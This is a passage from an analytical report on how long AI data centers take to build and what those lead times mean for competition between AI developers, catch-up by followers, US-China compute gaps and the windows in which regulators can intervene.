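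This is only moderate evidence against the forecast. The newer growth rates may average over several years, and spending is a rough measure of the chips a company can use. The original 2.2 was also a weak basis for a trend, because it came from two estimates of OpenAI's spending, $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later. And the predicted slowdown was small for the first year anyway.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. This rate can't be compared directly with 2.2-fold growth in dollars, because chips improve. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, sales are growing only about 1.9-fold in dollars. The leading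 developers can therefore grow threefold or fourfold a year only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

The record for the largest single site has grown faster still, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, based on ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Much of the increase comes from using more electricity. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rest comes from chips that do more work per watt.

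That record shows no slowdown yet. Extending the seven-month trend to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million on November 30.

The largest site may fall well below the trend for part of 2027. In June 2026, Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch's later projection has Colossus 2 growing to 1.82 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, still close to the trend. The next record would be a Google site called Goodnight, with 2.0 million in October, when the trend implies about 4 million. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 3.5 million, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million, should follow within three months. Epoch treats this as a return to the trend, though both sites would be somewhat below its central line.

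Lengthening lead times would produce such a gap, but a few months between record holders could also be due to chance. If Cedar Rapids and Hyperion also slip well into 2028, the evidence for a slowdown will be much stronger.

Growth could also slow because budgets can't keep rising. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, calculates that the computing power of the largest training system grows 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while its cost grows 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the essay, spending $770 billion would be impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, growth would come only from better chips and would fall to about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take more than 20 years.

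One commenter on the essay thought 1.4-fold was too low, because chip production could keep growing and Nvidia's large profit margins could shrink. The author replied that lower margins would shorten those 20-odd years by less than three.

If money is the limit, orders should stop growing while suppliers still deliver on time, whereas if lead times are the limit, orders should keep growing and the queues should get longer. Orders were still growing quickly in late 2026, which fits the lead-time explanation better, but no one can test the financial explanation unless developers run short of money.

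### Forecasts and outcomes

When Epoch AI opened its data center database in November 2025, it predicted that five sites would pass one gigawatt of total facility power during 2026. The outcomes below are in total power, which is IT power plus the default overhead from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (20% for the large cloud companies and 40% for others).

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome by November 30, 2026 | Delay |
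|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | Passed between February 9 and March 23 | 1 to 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February | Passed between April 6 and June 15 | 1 to 3.5 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March, borderline | About 0.76 GW | At least 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May | About 0.81 GW | At least 6 months |
| Abilene | July | Passed around November 1 (estimate) | 3 to 4 months |

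Three of the five sites passed one gigawatt, and all five missed their target dates. Epoch's dates for the largest sites can easily be off by three months, so the short delays could be measurement errors, but such errors should also have made some sites appear early. The three sites that passed one gigawatt took 13 to 29 months from land clearing, in the lower part of Epoch's 2025 range of 1 to 3.6 years.

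The other two misses probably have different causes. Microsoft's site, which Epoch now calls Fairwater Atlanta, has hardly grown since June, so it may be smaller than Epoch first estimated. Prometheus looks more like a real delay. In June, Epoch expected it to reach a million H100-equivalents on October 1, but at the end of November Epoch listed 770,000, about the same as in May.

Other forecasts from that time did better. Epoch predicted 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in 2026, slightly below the actual figure. It expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in March 2026, and its records show 450,000 H100-equivalents there by April 16. The date for the full campus has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

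Hyperion's projected completion date, by contrast, has moved earlier. When Epoch made its argument about lead times, it expected the campus to be finished in late 2029 or 2030 and used it as an example of a four- to five-year project. By November 2026, Epoch projected completion in 2028, with 1,632 megawatts of IT power. If that date holds, Hyperion will have taken little more than three years, even though it was one of the main examples of a slow, very large project.

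## What the delay does to a race between developers

In a capability race, developers try to reach some level of capability before their rivals because arriving first is worth more. A lead time that is the same for everyone slows the whole industry without changing who is ahead. Lead time does affect the race when developers notice each other's projects at different times, or when one has spare hardware and another doesn't.

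Speed in such a race can mean three things. The frontier speed is how quickly the best available models improve. Epoch AI tracks it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, a gain of about one point a month. The catch-up lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability level and another matching it. The reaction lag is the time a developer needs to answer a rival's move by adding equivalent capacity. A follower can stay four months behind for years, even if it would need 17 months to match a rival's new campus with its own.

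### When the rival finds out

Suppose developers A and B each need 16 months from land clearing to a working cluster, as at Abilene and New Carlisle, and then six months to train a model. A clears land at month 0, opens its cluster at month 16 and finishes its model at month 22. The table shows when B's response is ready relative to the opening of A's cluster.

| B starts to respond when | B builds a campus (16 months) | B puts new chips in a powered building (6 months) | B rents a running cluster (1 month) |
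|---|---|---|---|
| It sees A's cleared land, month 1 | 1 month behind | 9 months ahead | 14 months ahead |
| A's cluster opens, month 16 | 16 months behind | 6 months behind | 1 month behind |
| A finishes its model, month 22 | 22 months behind | 12 months behind | 7 months behind |

If B responds to the cleared land by building, it opens one month after A. If it waits to see how good A's model is before building, it opens 22 months after A, though it builds at the same speed in both cases. Faster construction helps less than earlier notice. Even if both companies could build in eight months, B would open 14 months behind if it waited for A's finished model.

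B opens one month behind only if it already has land, money and permits. If getting them takes another six months, the gap grows to seven. But a developer's plans often become public before land clearing starts. A rival that read Vantage's first stormwater application for Port Washington would have had more than three months' notice before work began there.

B can wait much longer to respond if it rents a cluster, provided that someone has one to spare, as SpaceX did for Anthropic. Renting also gives rivals less warning, because there is no cleared land to photograph. If A rented a cluster at month 0, it could start training at month 1 and finish its model at month 7. A rival that first learned of the project from the finished model, and then built a campus, would open it 22 months after A started training.

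### Committing on a forecast

While a campus is under construction, the record it aims at keeps moving. With the capacity of the largest site doubling every seven months, the record grows over a 16-month build by a factor of

2^(16/7) ≈ 4.9.

A site planned to match today's largest will therefore be about one fifth the size of the largest site by the time it opens. A developer that wants to match the largest site at that point has to plan for nearly five times the size of today's largest, or three to nine times across the range of growth rates in Epoch AI's simulations.

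Abilene shows how hard this is. When Crusoe and its partners started the last six buildings in March 2025, the largest site was Colossus 1, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The complete Abilene campus was designed to have five times as many. By the time it was due to be finished, 20 months later, Colossus 2 was already larger.

Each developer has to commit money based on a forecast of what its rivals will build, because waiting to see what they finish would take too long. This can lead all of them to plan for more chips, since a shortage may cost more than a surplus. A developer can rent out spare chips, but one that runs short has to turn customers away or pay the prices Anthropic paid in 2026.

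Suppose B thinks A's next site will have between 1 and 3 million H100-equivalents, with every size equally likely, and that falling one H100-equivalent short of A is three times as bad for B as having one to spare. B should then build 2.5 million, the size at which A is three times as likely to build less as to build more. If A reasons the same way, it also builds 2.5 million. Next time, each expects the other to build 2.5 million, give or take a million, and so plans for 3 million.

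In this example, the escalation stops only when developers run out of money or suppliers. The example assumes that a shortage of chips costs a developer more than a surplus. That could be wrong if every developer has overbuilt, because nobody would want the spare chips.

Long building times can also make a developer commit before it knows whether it needs the capacity. Economists treat an investment that a company can postpone as an option, which is valuable because the company can wait for more information before committing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews research that includes models in which rivals either delay such investments or rush to make them first.

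Suppose a campus costs $10 billion, and in 16 months its developer will learn whether demand is strong or weak, which are equally likely. The campus will earn $1 billion a month from then on if demand is strong, and will be worthless if it is weak. Waiting for the news before building saves the developer an expected $5 billion, because it might not need the campus. But if demand is strong, the developer loses $1 billion in revenue for every month that construction takes.

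| Building time | Expected revenue lost by waiting | Expected cost saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 billion | Wait |
| 8 months | $4 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| 16 months | $8 billion | $5 billion | Commit now |

The longer building takes, the less a developer gains by holding back. A rival reduces that gain further if customers who leave during the wait don't return.

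The same delay can also steady a race. A developer that builds a campus can't surprise a rival that watches satellite images, and neither can add a new campus within a few months of hearing a rumor. The advance notice gives them time to negotiate, and rivals can see when a developer cancels a campus. But advance notice calms a race only if developers expect to find what they see tolerable. On balance, long lead times probably intensify competition over money and sites, where commitments come early. They calm competition over a period of a few months, though developers can still use their existing chips more intensively for training or cut safety work.

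### What the race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the temptation to cut safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

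Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already wins with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now has an extra risk ε of disaster. The two effects balance when

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n).

If this is above 1, the teams take every precaution. The next table uses the paper's formulas for two teams with maximum enmity.

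| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, μ = 1 | Chance of disaster, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A larger μ makes the race safer because capability matters more than skimping on safety. Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to take risks. When everything is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, capped at 1. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more gives no chance of disaster.

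The model doesn't include building times, but long ones make its assumptions more realistic. A developer can do little to change the size of its clusters over a few months, so that part of its capability is fixed, but it can shorten a safety review in a day. Satellite images and announcements also make the size of the clusters public. The leads between developers are small as well. On Epoch AI's index, the best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 score within about four points of one another, which is roughly four months of progress.

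*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result about information. Developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, as it does in the 2013 model, where the highest score always wins. Today's developers sell competing models and overtake one another, so seeing each other's campuses probably does more good than harm. This would change if a small lead allowed one company to automate its research and pull away.

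Fudenberg and Koh model a race that unfolds over time. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm. If another month would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm has a reason to continue even if its rival stops. If the gain is only 1%, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. When each firm sees immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop by the point where the gain no longer exceeds the risk.

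If news of a stop travels too slowly, the firms can get stuck racing forever, because a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time. If news travels fairly quickly, the firms always stop eventually, and under certain conditions their overshoot is at most proportional to the average detection delay. Quick news also has a drawback, because each firm would like the other to stop first and can wait for proof that it has.

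Developers could check an agreement to slow construction more easily than one to pause training, because a halt in construction would be visible within weeks, while a halt in training can stay secret. OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days after the fact. An agreement to slow construction would still leave developers free to use the chips they already had. Other recent models also treat secrecy as a problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes Fudenberg and Koh as finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

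The assumption that a stop is permanent is more realistic for a canceled campus than for a paused training run. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, so a rival that saw one had little reason to stop as well.

### How followers catch up within months

Followers draw level in less than a year, which is sooner than would be expected if lead times set the pace of the whole race. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. Of the projects described above, only the first Colossus cluster took as little as four months to build.

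Epoch's method makes the lag look short. For each day, Epoch finds the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated retests. The average lag rises to six months if its score has to be higher outright.

Counting from release to release gives an even longer lag. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above GPT-5, which had come out more than eight months earlier. Epoch measures how out of date the best open model is, so it counts back to the last day on which nobody had clearly surpassed Kimi K2.6's level, rather than to the day OpenAI first reached it. A follower needs closer to eight months to match a particular rival.

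Other tests suggest a lag of more than four months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, compared with about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that weren't public, so developers couldn't easily tune a model to them. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, likewise concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, though private testers may have exaggerated the gap by running the open models through outside providers.

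| Comparison | Catch-up lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open and closed models in cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The best overall estimate is that followers are probably six to eight months behind the leader, only about half the length of a 16-month build. They can stay this close because matching last year's model doesn't require this year's largest campus.

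Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Epoch's data. It scored 148 in January 2026, close to GPT-5, for which Epoch's speculative estimate is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as many. On 10,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak, Kimi K2.5 would take

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 1.9 million seconds, or 22 days.

A cluster of that size is a tenth as large as Colossus 1 was when it opened. Many companies already have that much compute.

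A developer can also move chips between uses. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of AI companies' compute spending goes to experiments. A company that gave its largest run 30% of its chips instead of 10% would triple the run's computing power within days, an increase that takes the record site about 11 months. It can do this only once or twice, and each time leaves fewer chips for its experiments or its customers.

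Better methods explain part of the difference in computation between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. If the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year, the six months between the two models account for a factor of only 1.7. Something else must explain the remaining factor of almost seven, unless the estimate for GPT-5 is far too high.

Developers who are behind can copy the leaders. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first of that kind. Copying takes time even when the method is clear, because the follower still has to train a model, which takes perhaps three months. The leaders can also copy the followers, particularly those that publish their models.

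Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, probably helps followers more. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. That is far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining, but 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. The evidence in Epoch AI's essay weakly suggests that distillation can cut the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The savings shrink if the leaders keep their best models private.

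Reinforcement learning can then improve the copy within weeks on existing hardware. Distillation can't entirely replace reinforcement learning, because a model needs its own trial and error to become reliable at long tasks.

Followers plan their models and order their chips long before they see the models they later match, so a short catch-up lag also doesn't mean that they react within a few months. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the newest American models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot had almost certainly started work on it before Amodei spoke.

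Kimi K3's results didn't refute his estimate either. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) bases its headline on rankings in which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it far behind the best American models at hacking. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 known security flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

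Followers can compete with the leaders without matching them at everything. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Lead times therefore limit how quickly the leaders can raise the frontier by adding hardware, but they have much less effect on how soon others reach the same level. Followers still need new hardware in the long run. If a company with a tenth of a leader's chips added none while the leader's stock tripled in a year, it would end the year with a thirtieth. A follower's short lag today depends partly on chips it ordered a year or more ago.

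### Could software outrun the hardware delay?

AI systems that do research could help training methods improve faster without any new construction. The research organization Forethought calls the extreme case a software intelligence explosion. Its rough research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines this as better software multiplying effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year on the same hardware. The note puts the chance at 10 to 40%.

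The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need chips. As Forethought reports it, Epoch AI expressed this with a standard formula for economic output:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labor, including work done by AI systems. The parameter ρ describes how well labor can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labor can't raise the speed above a ceiling. With today's computing power set to 1 and α to one half, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ).

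| ρ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Epoch used −0.4, based on an estimate for American manufacturing. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely, because factory data cover small changes in the number of workers, not millions of researchers who also think faster and better. As methods improve, each experiment also needs less computation, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments.

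A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest runs are informative. Forethought replies that the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so such experiments became rarer, yet software progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection. But the total number of chips rose enormously over the same period, so the record can't show what would happen to software progress if that number stayed fixed.

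Software progress could raise effective compute more than a building project does, even without a software explosion. At the current rate of threefold improvement a year, better methods multiply effective compute by 4.3 during a 16-month build, nearly as much as the record site grows. If AI doubled the speed of research, the factor would be 19. Epoch's ceiling of six times today's speed allows for that doubling, although new ideas may become harder to find.

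An April 2026 Epoch AI essay described the gains from AI research assistance as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and predicted that this would change within a few years. Faster software progress would make a new campus less urgent but existing chips more valuable, because AI researchers run on chips too. A company with ten times as many chips could run more AI researchers and test more ideas. Followers might then fall further behind even if nobody built a new campus, unless the new methods leaked quickly.

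### The United States and China

Chips are the clearest American advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip production is behind. Some companies get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services.

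The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data was Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Colossus 1 had passed that size 10 to 16 months earlier. The hardware gap is therefore longer than the average seven-month gap in models, as one would expect if Chinese developers partly make up for having less hardware through efficiency and distillation. But Epoch's database concentrates on the United States and may not include larger Chinese sites.

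China has the advantage in electricity because it adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States, and a finished campus there is less likely to have to wait for a power line. Building speed is harder to compare because Epoch's data include two sizes for Zhangbei but no construction start date, so there is no lead time to compare with Abilene's 16 months.

Faster construction would help China little as long as its projects have to wait for chips. If China could make or import chips freely, faster construction would let its projects start running sooner, and its developers might respond to a new American campus with one of their own before an American rival could.

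According to Epoch AI's essay, export controls and slow growth in Chinese chip production will probably keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, but what happens after that is less certain. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. Some Chinese companies may not be aiming for the frontier, since a company that competes on price can do well with last year's capabilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs.

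## When an outside authority can still intervene

An outside authority, such as a state regulator, a court or the European Commission, can change a training project only if it learns of the project in time and has some means of stopping it. The period when both conditions hold is the intervention window. The longest window is during campus construction, but stopping a project then takes more than a year to affect training. Once a run has started, a halt takes effect within hours, but the authority needs access to the developer and the power to give orders.

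| Stage | What outsiders can see | Length of window | When a stop takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Permits, grid applications, cleared land | 16 months or more | When the site would have opened |
| Chip purchase | Little, since most orders are private | 12 to 18 months from order to delivery | When the next racks would have arrived |
| Before the run | Only what the developer reports | Probably weeks or months | On the planned start date |
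| During the run | Electricity use | Three weeks to perhaps seven months | Within hours |
| Before release | Little without access to the model | Weeks | At once for customers, but not inside the company |

### Freezing new sites

If a government banned new AI data center sites on December 1, 2026, but let existing projects continue, the ban would not reduce capacity until April 2028. That is when a site started on the day of the ban would have opened its first building, at the pace of Abilene and New Carlisle.

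Sites already under way would keep opening in the meantime. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections, the size of the largest site rises from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. The later figure is about two and a half times Colossus 2's size at the end of November 2026.

The total grows by a similar factor. The dated projections for every site in the same data add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents at the start of December 2026 and 29.5 million at the start of April 2028. Some of those dates have since slipped, but even if only half of the additions arrived on time, the total would grow by two thirds before the ban had any effect.

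New York has tried a freeze of this kind on a smaller scale. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul halted new data centers of 50 megawatts or more for a year because of their effect on electricity bills and water, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The state can still issue permits for applications it had already accepted as complete. A data center that was due to break ground that month would have opened around November 2027, so the first missing capacity would appear about four months after the moratorium is due to end. The data center operator Digital Realty expects the investment to move to other states, so the country as a whole may not lose any capacity.

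One advantage of an early freeze is that it wastes little money, because a developer that hasn't broken ground has spent far less than one with a finished building and chips on order.

### The Texas halt

Texas intervened later in the process, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs its main grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection and to connect no new ones until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centers accounted for about 90% of the requested power. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* reports that Abbott gave some data centers' failure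 to answer an earlier state survey on water and power as a reason for the audit.

The same day, ERCOT suspended its first group study of large customers and stopped approving data centers of 75 megawatts or more to draw power, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Suspending the study mostly delays campuses that are still far from opening, but withholding approval to draw power can remove capacity at once because it affects buildings that are otherwise ready. A freeze on connections can therefore reduce capacity more than a year sooner than a freeze on construction.

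Campuses that generated their own electricity were exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. But on September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers, including the air permits that gas plants usually need. For eight weeks, a developer without permits could not connect to the grid or get permission to build its own plant. The agency resumed issuing permits on November 16, and SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

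As of November 28, there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid halt. The commission was due to discuss the audit on December 17. If it lifts the halt that day, the halt will have lasted 136 days. A finished building that relied on the grid would have lost four and a half months of work. A campus that broke ground in August might lose nothing if its power still arrived before its first building was ready. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised another moratorium when she takes office in January.

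The halt held up far less than 474 gigawatts of projects that would have been built, because developers file requests for many projects they never build. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from the first study. Even the top tier equals about 51 campuses the size of Port Washington.

National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* criticizes the order for setting no end date and no standard for passing the audit. A developer could answer every question and still not know whether it qualified, and officials could favor some projects over others. A freeze meant to slow frontier AI would face the same complaint unless it defined which sites it covered.

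That would be hard to do from site records. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked more than 250 questions and that 95% of projects had responded by December 3. Abbott's list for the audit covers financing, power, water, effects on neighbors and ownership, but not what the chips will be used for. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and only six had agreed.

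When developers apply for a permit, they may not know what the cluster will run. Colossus 1 passed from xAI to Anthropic after it was built, and the Abilene expansion passed from OpenAI to Microsoft before construction finished. An authority can learn from a permit where a large cluster will be and who owns it, but it has to ask again once the chips are working to learn what runs there.

### Withholding chips

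An authority could limit capacity faster by stopping chip deliveries. In Memphis, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, so withholding racks from a finished hall would affect training within weeks. Stopping new production at the chip factory would take about half a year to have the same effect, because the factory would still finish the chips already in production.

Only a few companies would have to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear export controls cover. Belfield suggests that governments let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the developers accept oversight. The United States already restricts exports of such chips to China, but export controls don't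 cover chips that an American company buys for an American site, and they don't let officials check where a chip goes after its sale.

The chips themselves could one day enforce a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposals, including meters that count a chip's operations and stop it when its license runs out. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, that is at most

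10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

of the total.

Development time is the larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, a total of five and a half to eight years. Work that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, long enough to build four to six campuses one after another at Abilene's pace. H100s already contain counters that could do part of the job sooner, but the chips' owners can access them through the built-in software, so the counters would work mainly with companies that want to comply. Ansari also warns that chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies until the better mechanisms are ready.

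### Notice before a run

A planned run leaves almost no trace outside the company, so an authority depends on the developer to report it. The European Union requires developers to report general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk. Under *Article 52* of the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the threshold is met or "it becomes known that it will be met".

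The second condition is essential, because a large cluster passes 10²⁵ almost immediately. At 30% of their peak speed, Buildings 1 and 2 at Abilene would take

10²⁵ ÷ (255,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 131,000 seconds, or 36 hours.

A developer that waited until then and used the full two weeks would notify the Commission after the run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

The EU's AI Office expects earlier notice. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, advises developers to estimate the computation before a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that developers allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training whether a model will qualify.

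Developers must notify the Commission, but Article 52 doesn't make them wait for an answer before training. It also lets the Commission classify a model that the developer failed to report. The Act's other duties for these models affect how the developer proceeds more than notification does. These duties also apply from the start of pretraining, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

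The American reporting rule was weaker and short-lived. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on numerical precision. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, in January 2025. At Abilene's pace, a campus that broke ground the day Biden signed the order would have opened after Trump revoked it.

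Some states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Neither law requires a developer to get approval before starting a training run.

The next table compares how long each measure took to apply. The dates for the European duties and fines come from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* and SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

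| Measure | Signed or entered into force | First duties | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Within 90 days | 3 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months, or 24 months until the Commission could impose fines |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 12 months |

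All four delays before the first duties are shorter than the 16 months it takes to open the first building of a campus. Only the wait for European fines is longer. A government with a finished bill could therefore sign it when a developer breaks ground and have the rules in force before the first chips run. But the table leaves out the time it takes to agree on the law, which is the slowest part. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before these duties applied. The size of the largest site doubles every seven months, so it grows 3.3-fold during a 12-month wait and about elevenfold during a 24-month wait.

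The European and American rules rely on what developers report about themselves. According to Ansari, no jurisdiction can independently check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has reported every run.

Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 projections range from 61 to 528, depending on investment and the number of developers near the frontier. A regulator with enough staff to examine only ten models closely would have to raise the threshold or examine the rest superficially.

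### From notice to approval

Belfield proposes rules that tighten in stages. Developers would at first only have to tell the government about planned frontier runs, then also submit a risk assessment or a safety case, and eventually get approval before starting. Regulators already require this for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. He argues that the extra work would be small because developers already plan large runs carefully.

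The extra waiting could matter more than the extra work. If a regulator needed 60 days, a developer as quick as xAI in Memphis would have to apply about six weeks before its first rack arrived to avoid a delay. A company that ordered its chips a year earlier could do that, but one that rents a working cluster, as Anthropic did, would have to leave it idle or use it for something else during the review.

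A licensing system would also have to define what counts as a training run. A license that covered only pretraining would miss the later reinforcement learning, which can change a model's abilities a great deal. If every new month of reinforcement learning needed approval, a 60-day review would always lag behind the training.

### Stopping a run

Once a run has started, an authority may have only a few weeks to find it before it ends. Electricity use is the easiest sign to measure from outside, but Ansari points out that an authority can't use it to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often it would cause false alarms.

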